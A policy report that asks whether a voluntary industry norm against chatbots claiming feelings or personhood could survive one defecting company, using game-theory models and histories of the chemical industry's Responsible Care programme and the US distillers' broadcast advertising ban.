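# Whether Voluntary Limits on Human-Like AI Design Can Survive a Defector: Evidence from Alcohol, Games and Advertising

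## The proposed norm and what survival means

AI chatbots now talk well enough that many people respond to them much as they would to a person. Companies partly control how far their products encourage this, because they decide whether a chatbot has a name and a voice, how much it remembers about the user, and whether it ever says it is lonely. Some AI executives and researchers want the industry to agree to limit these choices without waiting for a law.

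Suppose nine chatbot makers agree that their products will never claim to feel anything, and a tenth sells one that claims it does. The nine may lose customers and drop the rule one after another. Or the tenth may attract a small group of enthusiasts, with little change for anyone else. Companies in the alcohol, video game and advertising businesses have made comparable agreements. Some collapsed after a single breach, and others held for decades.

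### What Suleyman asked for

The best-known statement of the idea is *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, an essay of 19 August 2025 by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman (2025) imagines a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. He sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, and he regards the question as a distraction for now. He worries that many people will come to believe AI systems are conscious, and will then campaign for AI rights, AI citizenship and "model welfare" (the idea that developers may owe moral consideration to the systems they build). He expects this to feed delusions and dependence, and to add another dispute to already divided politics.

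He lists eight ingredients for such a system: fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, a claim of subjective experience, a sense of self, apparent motives of its own, the ability to set goals, and autonomy. He would let builders keep some of these, such as memory and planning, which he says make an assistant more useful. But he argues that an AI should not claim to have experiences, or feelings such as shame, guilt and jealousy, and must not play on human empathy by claiming that it suffers or wishes to live autonomously. He also argues that companies should not claim that their products are conscious or encourage that idea, and he wants designers to build in small interruptions that remind users what they are talking to.

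The norm still allows a chatbot to have a personality. Suleyman calls this "Personality without personhood", and he describes himself as fixated on building the most useful and supportive AI companion he can imagine. On this view, a chatbot may recognise that a user is grieving, respond kindly, and remember the dead person's name the following week, but it may not say that it grieves too.

Suleyman never sets out in one place why this should be a norm for the whole industry rather than Microsoft's own policy, but his premises imply the argument. Building a seemingly conscious AI takes no expensive training, only paid access to an existing model, some instructions in plain English and ordinary code, so it is within reach of "anyone with access to a laptop and some cloud credits". If Microsoft alone abstains, people will encounter such AI elsewhere, and the movement for AI rights that he fears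 can grow without Microsoft's customers. So he asks for an agreed declaration of what AIs are and are not, and for shared design principles. He adds that the reminders of an AI's limits may have to come "perhaps by law".

Suleyman calls the arrival of seemingly conscious AI inevitable, but in the same essay he hopes for a norm against it. These positions are consistent only if the norm is meant to keep such products rare and disreputable rather than eliminate them. This lower standard is probably the fair test of whether the norm survives.

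His claim that seemingly conscious AI will not arise by accident is weaker. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?*, a Google DeepMind paper, that models pick up human-like talk from their training text. They cite an earlier analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained statements that would sound human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Francesca Rossi, who leads responsible AI at IBM, similarly argued in an IBM article that language, memory and empathy each have a practical use, and that the appearance of consciousness comes from combining them. Enforcers of an industry agreement would therefore have to distinguish a lapse, in which a model expresses a feeling its maker tried to train away, from an open breach, in which a company advertises a chatbot with feelings.

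### The features at issue

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish the human-like cues that designers put into a product from the human qualities that users attribute to it. A company can make promises only about the cues. In this report, "personhood-suggesting design" means design that leads users to think an AI system is a person or has feelings, desires or a life of its own. "The norm" means the proposed industry rule against such design.

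Akbulut and colleagues list nineteen human-like features without ranking them. The ones that matter most for the norm appear below, ordered roughly from mild to strong, with examples from their list.

| Feature | Example | Suleyman's 2025 position | What a maker loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person speech | "I'm available to help you anytime" | No objection | Ordinary conversational ease |
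| Name and voice | Alexa, Siri | No objection | Hands-free use, a recognisable brand |
| Memory of the user | "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band" | Keep, with care | Continuity between conversations |
| Expressed emotion | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" | Leave out | Some warmth |
| Claimed attachment or suffering | "I feel lonely when you're not around" | Leave out | Little in an assistant, much in a companion |
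| Claim to be human | "Treat me like you would any other person" | Leave out | Almost nothing in an assistant |

The features in the top half of the table are useful. Voice lets people use an assistant while driving or cooking, and memory spares them from explaining themselves every time. As for the word "I", IBM's article describes Suleyman as urging developers to remove phrases like "I think", but his essay contains no such request, and the disclaimer he offers as an example ("As an AI model I don't have consciousness") uses "I". Companies that followed a rule against any of these features would have to sell a worse product, and some would surely refuse.

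For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot displayed one of fifteen assigned behaviours or none, and asked 628 Americans, then 3,646 people in four countries, to rate the chatbots. When the chatbot claimed a romantic relationship with the user ("my darling"), raters in both studies liked it less, trusted it less and even found it less human-like. A company that gave up such talk would probably lose nothing and might benefit. The same can't be said of mild emotional phrases, because Anthis and colleagues do not report that they lowered ratings among the Americans. Reminders that the chatbot is an AI did lower liking and trust in that group, which is a problem for Suleyman's interruptions.

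The raters, however, were reading other people's conversations. Someone who seeks out a companion chatbot, which is built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user, may well want what the raters disliked. Akbulut and colleagues observe that companion products such as Replika depend on users attributing human states to them. The norm makes a general assistant slightly less warm, but it may put a companion company out of business, so the tenth company in the example is more likely to be one that makes companion chatbots.

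### Where a rule could draw its line

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a draft scale with four levels. A machine at level 0, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, does not act human. At level 1 it has human-like features but tells users plainly that it is a machine. At level 2 it says "I", hints at having intentions, and does not correct the user's assumptions. At level 3 it claims to have emotions, desires or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues want level 1 to be the standard for most applications and would permit level 3 only in rare life-or-death cases, such as talking someone out of suicide.

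The nine companies' promise falls between levels 2 and 3, since it lets their chatbots sound like someone but not claim to be someone. Suleyman's wish for an AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" puts him closer to level 1. The stricter line would protect more people, but it would affect every conversation, even routine ones. The looser line requires much less of the big companies. Akbulut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers already trained most general-purpose chatbots to disavow sentience. An agreement at the looser line would therefore mostly write down existing practice, so it would be easier to sign, but a long list of signatories would prove little.

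Even the looser line is hard to police. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test for 14 human-like behaviours in chatbot conversations. To check the test's automated judges, three people rated each of 924 exchanges. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the chatbot had claimed a personal history, such as a childhood, but only 71% of the time on whether it had claimed emotions and 69% on sentience. Raters often agree by luck when there are only two answers, so Ibrahim and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.62 for personal history, 0.31 for emotions and 0.27 for sentience. Inspectors with a written code and worked examples would presumably agree more often than crowd workers with short instructions.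 Still, "never claim a childhood" is a rule that an inspector could enforce now, while "never claim to feel" is not quite clear enough. For example, it is uncertain whether "I'm glad that helped" counts as a claim to feel.

It is also unclear how much a rule on claims would change users' beliefs. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Koreans to rate how conscious an AI seemed in 99 passages written by Claude 3 Opus. Passages in which the AI reflected on itself or expressed its own emotions tended to score higher, while knowledge-heavy passages tended to score lower. This is encouraging for the norm because self-reflection and emotion are close to what it would restrict.

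However, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed not to pretend to be human or ascribe human characteristics to itself. The chatbot was in effect already following the norm, but 75% of users still rated it as conscious. That figure probably overstates their belief. When they explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about a third mentioned the flow of conversation and fewer than one in two hundred mentioned consciousness. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people, a name, a casual style and a warmer manner made the chatbot seem more human-like but had no significant effect on how conscious it seemed.

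The two papers are compatible. Kang and colleagues compared passages with one another, so their result concerns what strengthens or weakens the impression. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured the impression when the claims were absent and found that it was strong. A rule on claims can plausibly weaken the impression, but fluent conversation seems to produce much of it, and no chatbot maker will give up fluent conversation.

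### The parties to a restraint

The same few roles recur in every industry that has tried voluntary limits. Adherents are the companies that keep to a limit. Each of the other roles needs an example to explain it.

- A *voluntary restraint* is a limit on a product or its marketing that companies accept without a law requiring it. American distillers kept their advertisements off television for decades in this way.
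- A *trade body* is an association of competing companies that writes and polices a shared code, as the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States does for those distillers.
- A *gatekeeper* is a company whose refusal keeps a product from its customers. Console makers such as Sony and Nintendo can turn away a game that has no age rating.
- A *backstop* is a law, regulator or court that can act when the voluntary restraint fails. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue an advertiser that ignores the advertising industry's own review body.
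- A *defector* openly breaks a restraint that others keep, usually for commercial gain. Seagram did so in 1996 when it bought television time for whisky.
- A *dissenter* rejects a restraint because it thinks the restraint is wrong. The nearest case in AI is Anthropic, whose published constitution for its Claude models treats their moral status as an open question, a position that Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, attacks.

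Defectors and dissenters can look identical from outside because neither follows the norm. But a defector is acting for profit and may return to the norm if a gatekeeper blocks its access to customers. A dissenter disagrees with the norm, and might be right to. The same pressure might make it comply without persuading it.

### Three questions for every case

The test for each restraint begins at the first open breach and has three parts: whether the other companies kept the restraint, what happened to the defector, and whether consumers still encountered the practice it was meant to limit. In this report, a restraint survives if most adherents keep it and the defector complies again, loses its access to customers or stays marginal. The third part tests whether survival was worth anything, since a restraint can survive while consumers still encounter the practice.

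Suppose the nine companies in the earlier example all keep their promise and the tenth never gets more than 2% of the market. If that 2% is largely isolated people looking for a companion, the norm has protected most users but not the ones who most needed it.

The nine could even supply the forbidden practice themselves if they also rent their models to outside developers, which is all the access that Suleyman's recipe requires. A developer who never made the promise doesn't break it by instructing a rented model to say it misses the user. Each of the nine could truthfully report that its own chatbot never claims to feel, while an app running on one of their models tells users it was lonely all weekend.

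Adherents can also keep to the letter of the rule while evading its intent, for example by replacing "I was lonely" with "it was quiet here without you". The new wording sits at level 2 on Babel and colleagues' scale, and raters would probably disagree about it. Inspectors may also miss violations if they read only first replies. In AnthroBench's five-exchange conversations, nine of the 14 behaviours made at least half of their first appearances after the opening exchange, so these inspectors would clear products that break the rule a few messages later.

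The opposite mismatch is also possible. If most customers dislike a chatbot that calls them darling, as the readers in Anthis and colleagues' studies did, the nine could abandon their agreement and consumers would still seldom encounter that practice, so its rarity could not be credited to the agreement.

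## How one defector can undo a shared restraint

If one of ten chatbot makers breaks a shared promise, whether the other nine keep it depends largely on what each would gain by breaking it too. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) worked out the general form of this problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. His first example is ice hockey players who still played without helmets in 1969, after a stick had injured one player's brain. One player told Newsweek that this was foolish, that he went without a helmet "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player went without a helmet even after vowing to wear one from then on, whatever anyone said.

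### The smallest coalition worth joining

In Schelling's basic model, everyone faces the same yes-or-no choice, and the payoff from either answer depends only on how many others choose each way. He concentrates on a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by refusing restraint, whatever the others do, but everyone gains as more of the others restrain themselves. If at least k actors restrain themselves, they do better than if nobody did, so k is the size of the minimum viable coalition. Its members may resent the free riders outside, who do better still, but they are right to prefer the coalition to no restraint at all.

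Suppose ten equal firms can each gain 3 from a feature such as having a chatbot tell users it misses them. Each firm that uses the feature also takes 0.5 from every firm, itself included, by reducing public trust. If no firm uses it, every firm gets 0. If all ten use it, each gains 3 and loses 5, for a net of −2.

With d defectors, an adherent gets −0.5d. Three defectors leave it with −1.5, which is still better than the −2 it would get if every firm defected. Four leave it with −2, so it gains nothing from the restraint. The minimum viable coalition is therefore seven firms. Each adherent gives up 3, and each member's restraint saves every firm 0.5, so it takes seven members to save each firm more than 3.

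None of this keeps any particular firm in the coalition. A firm that defects gains 3 and causes 5 in damage, of which it bears 0.5 and the other nine firms together bear 4.5. Its net gain is 2.5, whether it defects first or last.

So far, the defectors have not taken customers from adherents. If each defector also takes 0.25 from every adherent, because some users leave for a chatbot that tells them it misses them, an adherent gets −0.75d with d defectors. It can tolerate two defectors (−1.5) but not three (−2.25), so the minimum viable coalition rises to eight. The first defector takes 0.25 from each of nine rivals, or 2.25 in all, which raises its gain from switching to 4.75. Later defectors gain the same amount because, although they have fewer adherents to take customers from, they also stop losing customers to earlier defectors.

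| Defectors | Adherent gets | Defector gets | Adherent gets, with rivalry | Defector gets, with rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.75 | 4.75 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | – | −2 | – | −2 |

Each defection lowers the industry's total by 2 in both versions, since customers moving between firms don't change the total. But rivalry shifts more of the loss onto the adherents. They presumably feel it soonest when they sell to the same people as the defector, as Seagram's fellow distillers did.

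To keep all ten firms in the agreement, the penalty for defecting must exceed 2.5 in the first version and 4.75 in the second. Those figures assume that every defector is penalized. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the penalties must exceed 5 and 9.5. Inspectors would probably miss some breaches of a rule about claimed feelings, because Ibrahim and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a chatbot had claimed any.

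The adherents could instead threaten to abandon the restraint together. That would take a lone defector from 4.75 to −2, but it would also take the nine adherents from −0.75 to −2, so the defector has little reason to believe the threat.

Newcomers can also remove the gain from restraint. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a whale hunt. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse break even if there are enough of them, no matter how many others use the light for free. But whalers gain nothing from holding back, however many of them do so, if enough outsiders hunt without limit. The first version of the example is like the lighthouse, because seven adherents are enough however many firms enter the market. The version with rivalry is more like the whale hunt. Once eight newcomers of equal size use the feature, the original ten firms gain nothing even if they all hold back, since each gets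 −6 either way. Suleyman points out that anyone with a laptop can build a seemingly conscious AI, so there could be many newcomers, although a hobbyist would do far less damage than a full-sized firm.

### Why some firms stay in

Price-fixing cartels pose the same puzzle, because a member can earn more by leaving and selling freely at the price the others hold up. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, set out two conditions for a cartel to last. It is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Write πd(k) for the profit of each member when the cartel has k firms, and πc(k) for the profit of each outsider. The conditions are then:

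- Internal stability: πc(k − 1) ≤ πd(k)
- External stability: πd(k + 1) ≤ πc(k)

The "k − 1" represents the smaller cartel that remains after a member leaves. In this model, outsiders always earn more than members, but a member's departure weakens the cartel and lowers the price. A member deciding whether to leave therefore has to compare its present profit with what outsiders would earn at the lower price. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. Their proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms for as long as joining is profitable, which must stop because the number of firms is finite. With infinitely many tiny firms, no single exit moves the price, so every member gains by leaving and no cartel is stable.

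A stable cartel may not raise profits much, though. In their numerical example, three firms stay in the cartel whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With ten firms, their equations imply that the three members earn about 2% more than under open competition and the outsiders about 5% more. A cartel of all ten would earn each firm 33% more, but it would not be stable.

No group of the ten chatbot makers, whatever its size, meets the internal condition, because a member always gains 2.5 or 4.75 by leaving. Without a penalty for leaving, a firm will stay only if its exit would end something it values.

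A government's threat can have that effect. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003; journal version 2008), Dawson and Segerson imagine a regulator who sets a limit on an industry's total pollution and promises to tax every firm if the industry misses it. Their simplest case has two firms, each emitting 10 units and earning $100. Cutting emissions to e units costs a firm (10 − e)² dollars. The regulator sets the limit at 16 units in total and threatens a tax of $4 per unit.

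Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and keep $64. If both volunteer, they make the same cuts, avoid the tax and keep $96 each. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 units and keeps $84, while the other makes no cuts and keeps $100. The firms won't share the cuts, because each could raise its profit from $96 to $100 by leaving them to the other. One firm therefore makes all the cuts, since $84 is still more than the $64 it would keep if it gave up and the tax took effect.

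Dawson and Segerson find that in an industry of many identical firms, the only stable coalition that meets the target is the smallest one whose members prefer it to the tax. In a larger coalition, no member is indispensable, so somebody leaves. In the smallest one, every member knows that its exit would trigger the tax for every firm, including itself. This explains how some firms can keep an industry's promise while identical firms ignore it, but it can't predict which firms will do which.

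Even with the threat of a tax, a stricter target makes the coalition more fragile. If the regulator wants a total of 12 units, a firm that volunteers alone keeps only $36, the same as under the tax, so it is also stable for neither firm to volunteer. The threatened policy must also be worse for firms than what they promise to do, because they gain nothing by volunteering if the regulator would only require the same thing.

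By the same logic, the agreement among the ten chatbot makers could survive a breach. Suppose that, with rivalry, the adherents would all give up as soon as they did worse than in a free-for-all. Eight adherents could then hold together, because any firm that left would trigger the collapse and get −2 instead of −1.5. The first two firms to leave face no such deterrent. One open breach therefore need not lead to a series of exits, provided that each remaining firm believes the agreement would end with the next exit or the one after it. Firms that don't know how many exits the agreement can survive may well guess wrong.

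The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a chatbot maker cannot offset a rival's product that claims to be lonely, as a clean factory can offset a dirty one. The threat of a law would support the AI norm in the way Dawson and Segerson describe only if lawmakers held back while most companies kept to the norm, and a single notorious product might be enough to make them act. Somebody must also pay to police the agreement. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) write that no one before them had rigorously addressed that cost.

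### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In US polls, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

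Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. It required members to keep reducing their waste but did not say by how much. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the program's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could improve its members' environmental performance without penalties. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those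 expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Members improved more slowly than non-members in a regression that controlled for factors including size, public visibility and existing pollution. When King and Lenox also controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimate still showed members improving more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second method relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. On this evidence, the programme probably did not speed up its members' improvement, and it is less certain that it slowed it down.

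The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade. After 1990, non-members cleaned up faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined.

Their other finding concerns who signed up. Large, well-known and specialised chemical firms were more likely to join, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to lose. So were firms that polluted more than their peers. Economists call this adverse selection: a scheme attracts the participants it least wants, because they have the most to gain from belonging. A heavy polluter that joins looks the same from outside as a clean company. If it later has an accident, it can argue that it was following accepted practice. The disguise works only while outsiders cannot check. (Adverse selection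 is separate from moral hazard, in which a firm of any kind joins and then makes less effort because membership protects it.)

Dirty firms may also have joined for an innocent reason, since they had the most to learn from a programme that circulated good practice. Membership records can't show which motive prevailed. The link between membership and relative pollution was also modest, with a correlation of 0.08, against 0.30 for membership and firm size. King and Lenox did not find a spiral in which polluters rushed to join and clean firms left to protect their reputations.

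An AI code could still suffer from adverse selection, especially if companies could join by signing a statement of principles. A companion chatbot maker facing a lawsuit would benefit more from membership than a company that makes spreadsheet assistants.

### Whether audits helped

Later researchers had more years of data and tried harder to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Part of their method relied on companies joining as a whole. For example, strict air rules at a company's New Jersey plant might make membership cheaper for the company, and so bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, without directly changing the Louisiana plant's emissions. Membership that arises this way depends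 little on the Louisiana plant itself, which allows a fairer comparison.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The exact figure deserves some caution, because an earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution intensity, and only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that the programme reduced the average plant's pollution.

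*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members did better on safety. The same programme, with the same lack of penalties, seems to have worked for accidents but failed for emissions. A plausible reason is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, so the company benefits from following advice on avoiding one, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

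The industry eventually tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the critical research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members had to be certified by outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. If members were already safer, the auditors may have had little left to improve. Even so, audits only reveal breaches, and someone still has to penalise the members responsible.

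Andrew King later took a more hopeful view. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that his and Lenox's research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks. The accident study gives little support to the first claim, but the second fits the contrast he and Lenox drew with the nuclear power industry.

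American nuclear operators set up their own safety institute, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful in a detailed study. The industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the worked example's terms, nuclear operators had little rivalry and a penalty well above 4.75, while chatbot makers have intense rivalry and, so far, no comparable penalty within their own industry.

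### What the models leave out

The ten firms in the example are identical, unlike real firms. Schelling relaxes this assumption towards the end of his paper. When some actors lose more from restraint than others, those who lose least can form a coalition that those who lose most may never find worth joining. Companion chatbot companies are the obvious candidates for the group that loses most.

Suppose that nine assistant makers would each gain only 0.4 from a chatbot that says it misses people, while one companion company would gain 8. Without rivalry, the nine have no reason to follow the tenth, because each would lose 0.5 in trust. If the companies compete for customers, an assistant maker that follows comes out 2.15 ahead, almost entirely through customers it wins or keeps. A company may therefore adopt the feature even if it sees no merit in it. The AI norm's survival depends a great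 deal on whether companion chatbots draw users away from general assistants or mostly serve people the assistants weren't serving.

The example also assumes that customers want the feature. If they prefer the restrained product, the gain of 3 turns into a loss and nobody needs an agreement. Romantic talk may be a feature that customers would rather do without, judging by the ratings Anthis and colleagues collected. Perhaps more often, most customers prefer restraint but a minority wants the feature. The first defector then wins that minority, and a second has to share it, so the temptation shrinks with each breach instead of staying at 4.75. Posada modelled cartels whose members sell different products and similarly found that free riding does not necessarily arise.

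Schelling points out that a rule can change people's incentives just by existing. Hockey players avoided helmets partly out of vanity, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a chatbot that won't say it missed the user may seem cold if other chatbots say it, but normal if none do.

The model does not easily account for disagreement about the restraint itself. A dissenter may not accept that the feature reduces trust in the industry, or may think the restraint requires it to say something untrue. A penalty of 5 stops a firm that would gain 4.75 by defecting, but a firm that objects on principle might accept the penalty and carry on. The model also does not require the restraint to be good. Schelling notes in passing that the people who manage to organise themselves this way may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence, bigots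 running a boycott or conspirators building a monopoly.

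## The American ban on broadcast spirits advertising

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. They gave up both restraints on 7 November 1996, eight months after one large distiller, Joseph E. Seagram & Sons, put a whisky commercial on a cable channel. The ban had survived earlier breaches, so the simplest form of Schelling's problem, in which one firm defects and the others follow, may not fully explain why it ended.

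### Breaches the ban survived

The radio pledge came three years after the repeal of Prohibition. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950), the institute whose members made the pledge represented 90% of the country's manufacturing distillers. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, Elizabeth Board, a spokeswoman for the institute's successor, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), said the distillers had only just got their licences back and offered the ban as an olive branch. When television arrived, they treated it as "radio with pictures".

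Stations had a separate reason to refuse liquor advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had no authority to ban them. But it threatened stations that ran them with hearings over their licence renewals, according to the teaching site History Matters. So many stations promised, through the broadcasters' own code, not to sell airtime to distillers, who had also promised not to buy it.

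Stations seem to have refused liquor advertising more from fear than from conviction. In 1958 WOMT, a Wisconsin radio station, announced that it would take liquor advertising, then backed down when other broadcasters objected. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961) mentions a conference survey from around that time in which 65% of broadcasters approved of WOMT's plan but only 9% said they accepted such advertising themselves. A Florida station that had offered its time to distillers told Television Digest that it had found no takers.

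A more serious breach came in August 1961, when Publicker, a Philadelphia distiller outside the trade body, began advertising bourbon on about 30 stations, including two television stations. The trade body said it knew of no member that had done the same. That month Warren Magnuson and John Pastore, the senators who led the committees responsible for broadcasting, wrote to the broadcasters' association, warning that Congress "stands ready to move ahead with appropriate legislation" if self-regulation failed (quoted in Paisner, *Spirits on the Air?*, 1961).

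In 1964 the New York Times's radio station, WQXR, decided to accept liquor commercials after 10:30 p.m. Time reported that Muirhead's Scotch and Schenley, a large distiller, bought all the available slots. Magnuson and Pastore responded with a bill to ban spirits advertising from the air. LeRoy Collins, the president of the broadcasters' association, predicted that the bill would "go no farther" if other stations refused to copy WQXR. Market 1, a radio network, dropped its plan to take liquor advertising, and no ban became law.

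Collins was describing the bargain that Dawson and Segerson later modelled. According to Broadcasting (1964), broadcasters had always justified refusing spirits advertising as a way to avoid a law that might also take away their beer and wine advertising. The bargain mattered less to the distillers than to the stations because distillers had no beer advertising to lose.

### Seagram's campaign

In a 27-page memorandum in the autumn of 1995, Seagram executives set out a plan to advertise spirits on the air. Thomas Hemphill describes the memorandum in the policy magazine Regulation (1998). The executives thought stations might refuse the advertisements for fear of public criticism and federal retaliation, so they chose to introduce them gradually on cable and local stations, without announcing that Seagram would no longer observe the ban.

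The first spot, for Crown Royal whisky, ran on cable in March 1996 during an equestrian event. In June Seagram showed it on KRIS-TV, an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, and complained in a statement, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), that the ban penalised spirits when beer and wine faced no restrictions. The commercial shows a dog carrying a newspaper, labelled an obedience school graduate, and a second dog carrying the whisky, who is the valedictorian. It went off the air after a month, but in the autumn Seagram ran spots on independent stations near Boston and Houston.

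Two of Seagram's large rivals, IDV North America and Brown-Forman, which sells Jack Daniel's, told reporters they were inclined to end the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. United Distillers, the owner of Johnnie Walker, said it had no plans to advertise but fully supported Seagram's right to do so. On 7 November, DISCUS's eight-member policy board, representing about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to drop the ban.

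These companies are unlikely to have lost many customers to Seagram by then, because its commercials had appeared on only a handful of stations. Unlike the adherents in the ten-firm example, they seem to have preferred no restraint to full restraint even before anyone defected, and Seagram's defection gave them an occasion to say so.

### Why the ban was weak by 1996

DISCUS could not stop Seagram because the code contained no penalty for a member that broke the ban. The missing penalty does not explain why Seagram broke the ban when it did, since the code had lacked one for all 48 years of the television ban.

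Beer and wine makers had also been free to advertise for all of those 48 years, but distillers minded this more as their share of the market fell. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44% of the American alcohol market to 29%, while beer rose from 45% to 59%. The ban therefore covered a shrinking part of the market, and the brewers who gained from it had no reason to join. An agreement among makers of general AI assistants would have the same weakness if makers of companion chatbots stayed outside it and drew users away.

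Falling sales fit the timing somewhat better. Distillers sold about 200 million cases in 1979, their best year, and 135 million in 1996. But the ban held through most of that decline, and it isn't clear that advertising would have prevented the drop. Analysts quoted in Regulation blamed healthier habits, drink-driving laws and a general move away from strong drink. Most of the lost sales were in whiskies, while vodka, rum and tequila were gaining ground. That may be why Seagram ended up showing commercials for whiskies, including the declining Chivas Regal, although its agency had first approached cable channels about Absolut vodka.

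No large member had openly led a television campaign before Seagram. Publicker was an outsider, and Domecq Importers had attracted little attention by advertising its Presidente brandy on Spanish-language television for years. Seagram was too big to ignore, and a trade body can't easily present a ban as the industry's position when one of its best-known members is breaking it on air. Still, a big defector matters less if its rivals already want to abandon the ban, as several of Seagram's did.

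The political danger that had produced the ban had also faded. In 1936 distillers had recently lived through Prohibition, and staying off the radio was a small sacrifice to avoid a repeat. Sixty years later they risked little more than criticism, which was mild at first. After the Corpus Christi spot, Seagram counted about 100 calls from consumers, whose opinions were mixed. KRIS-TV's owner said that 6,000 viewers had responded to his station's telephone poll and that 70% of them accepted liquor advertising. People who call a television station are a poor sample of the public, but distillers would have seen no sign of a revolt in these responses.

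### The law that never came

In June 1996 Joseph Kennedy, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a bill to ban spirits advertising from radio and television. He called it the Just Say No Act (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Televised liquor ads draw Congressional attention*, 1996). By Dawson and Segerson's reasoning the bill was a poor deterrent, because it would only have written the distillers' own ban into law and left them where they started.

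The distillers might even have gained from a harsher response. A public backlash could have pushed beer commercials off the air too, and some industry analysts thought the distillers would benefit however the dispute ended. In May, Kennedy had proposed limiting all television advertising for alcohol between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. to pictures of the product with a voice-over. Brewers, who were spending $626 million a year on television, had far more to lose from that than Seagram did.

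President Clinton urged Seagram to return to the ban in his 15 June radio address, and after the November vote he told the whole industry to "get back on the ban". The FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, called the commercials "a troubling new development" in October and later asked television executives to refuse them. But his agency did not regulate advertising (Los Angeles Times, *Other News*, 1996). It licensed stations, which gave it power over them but not over distillers.

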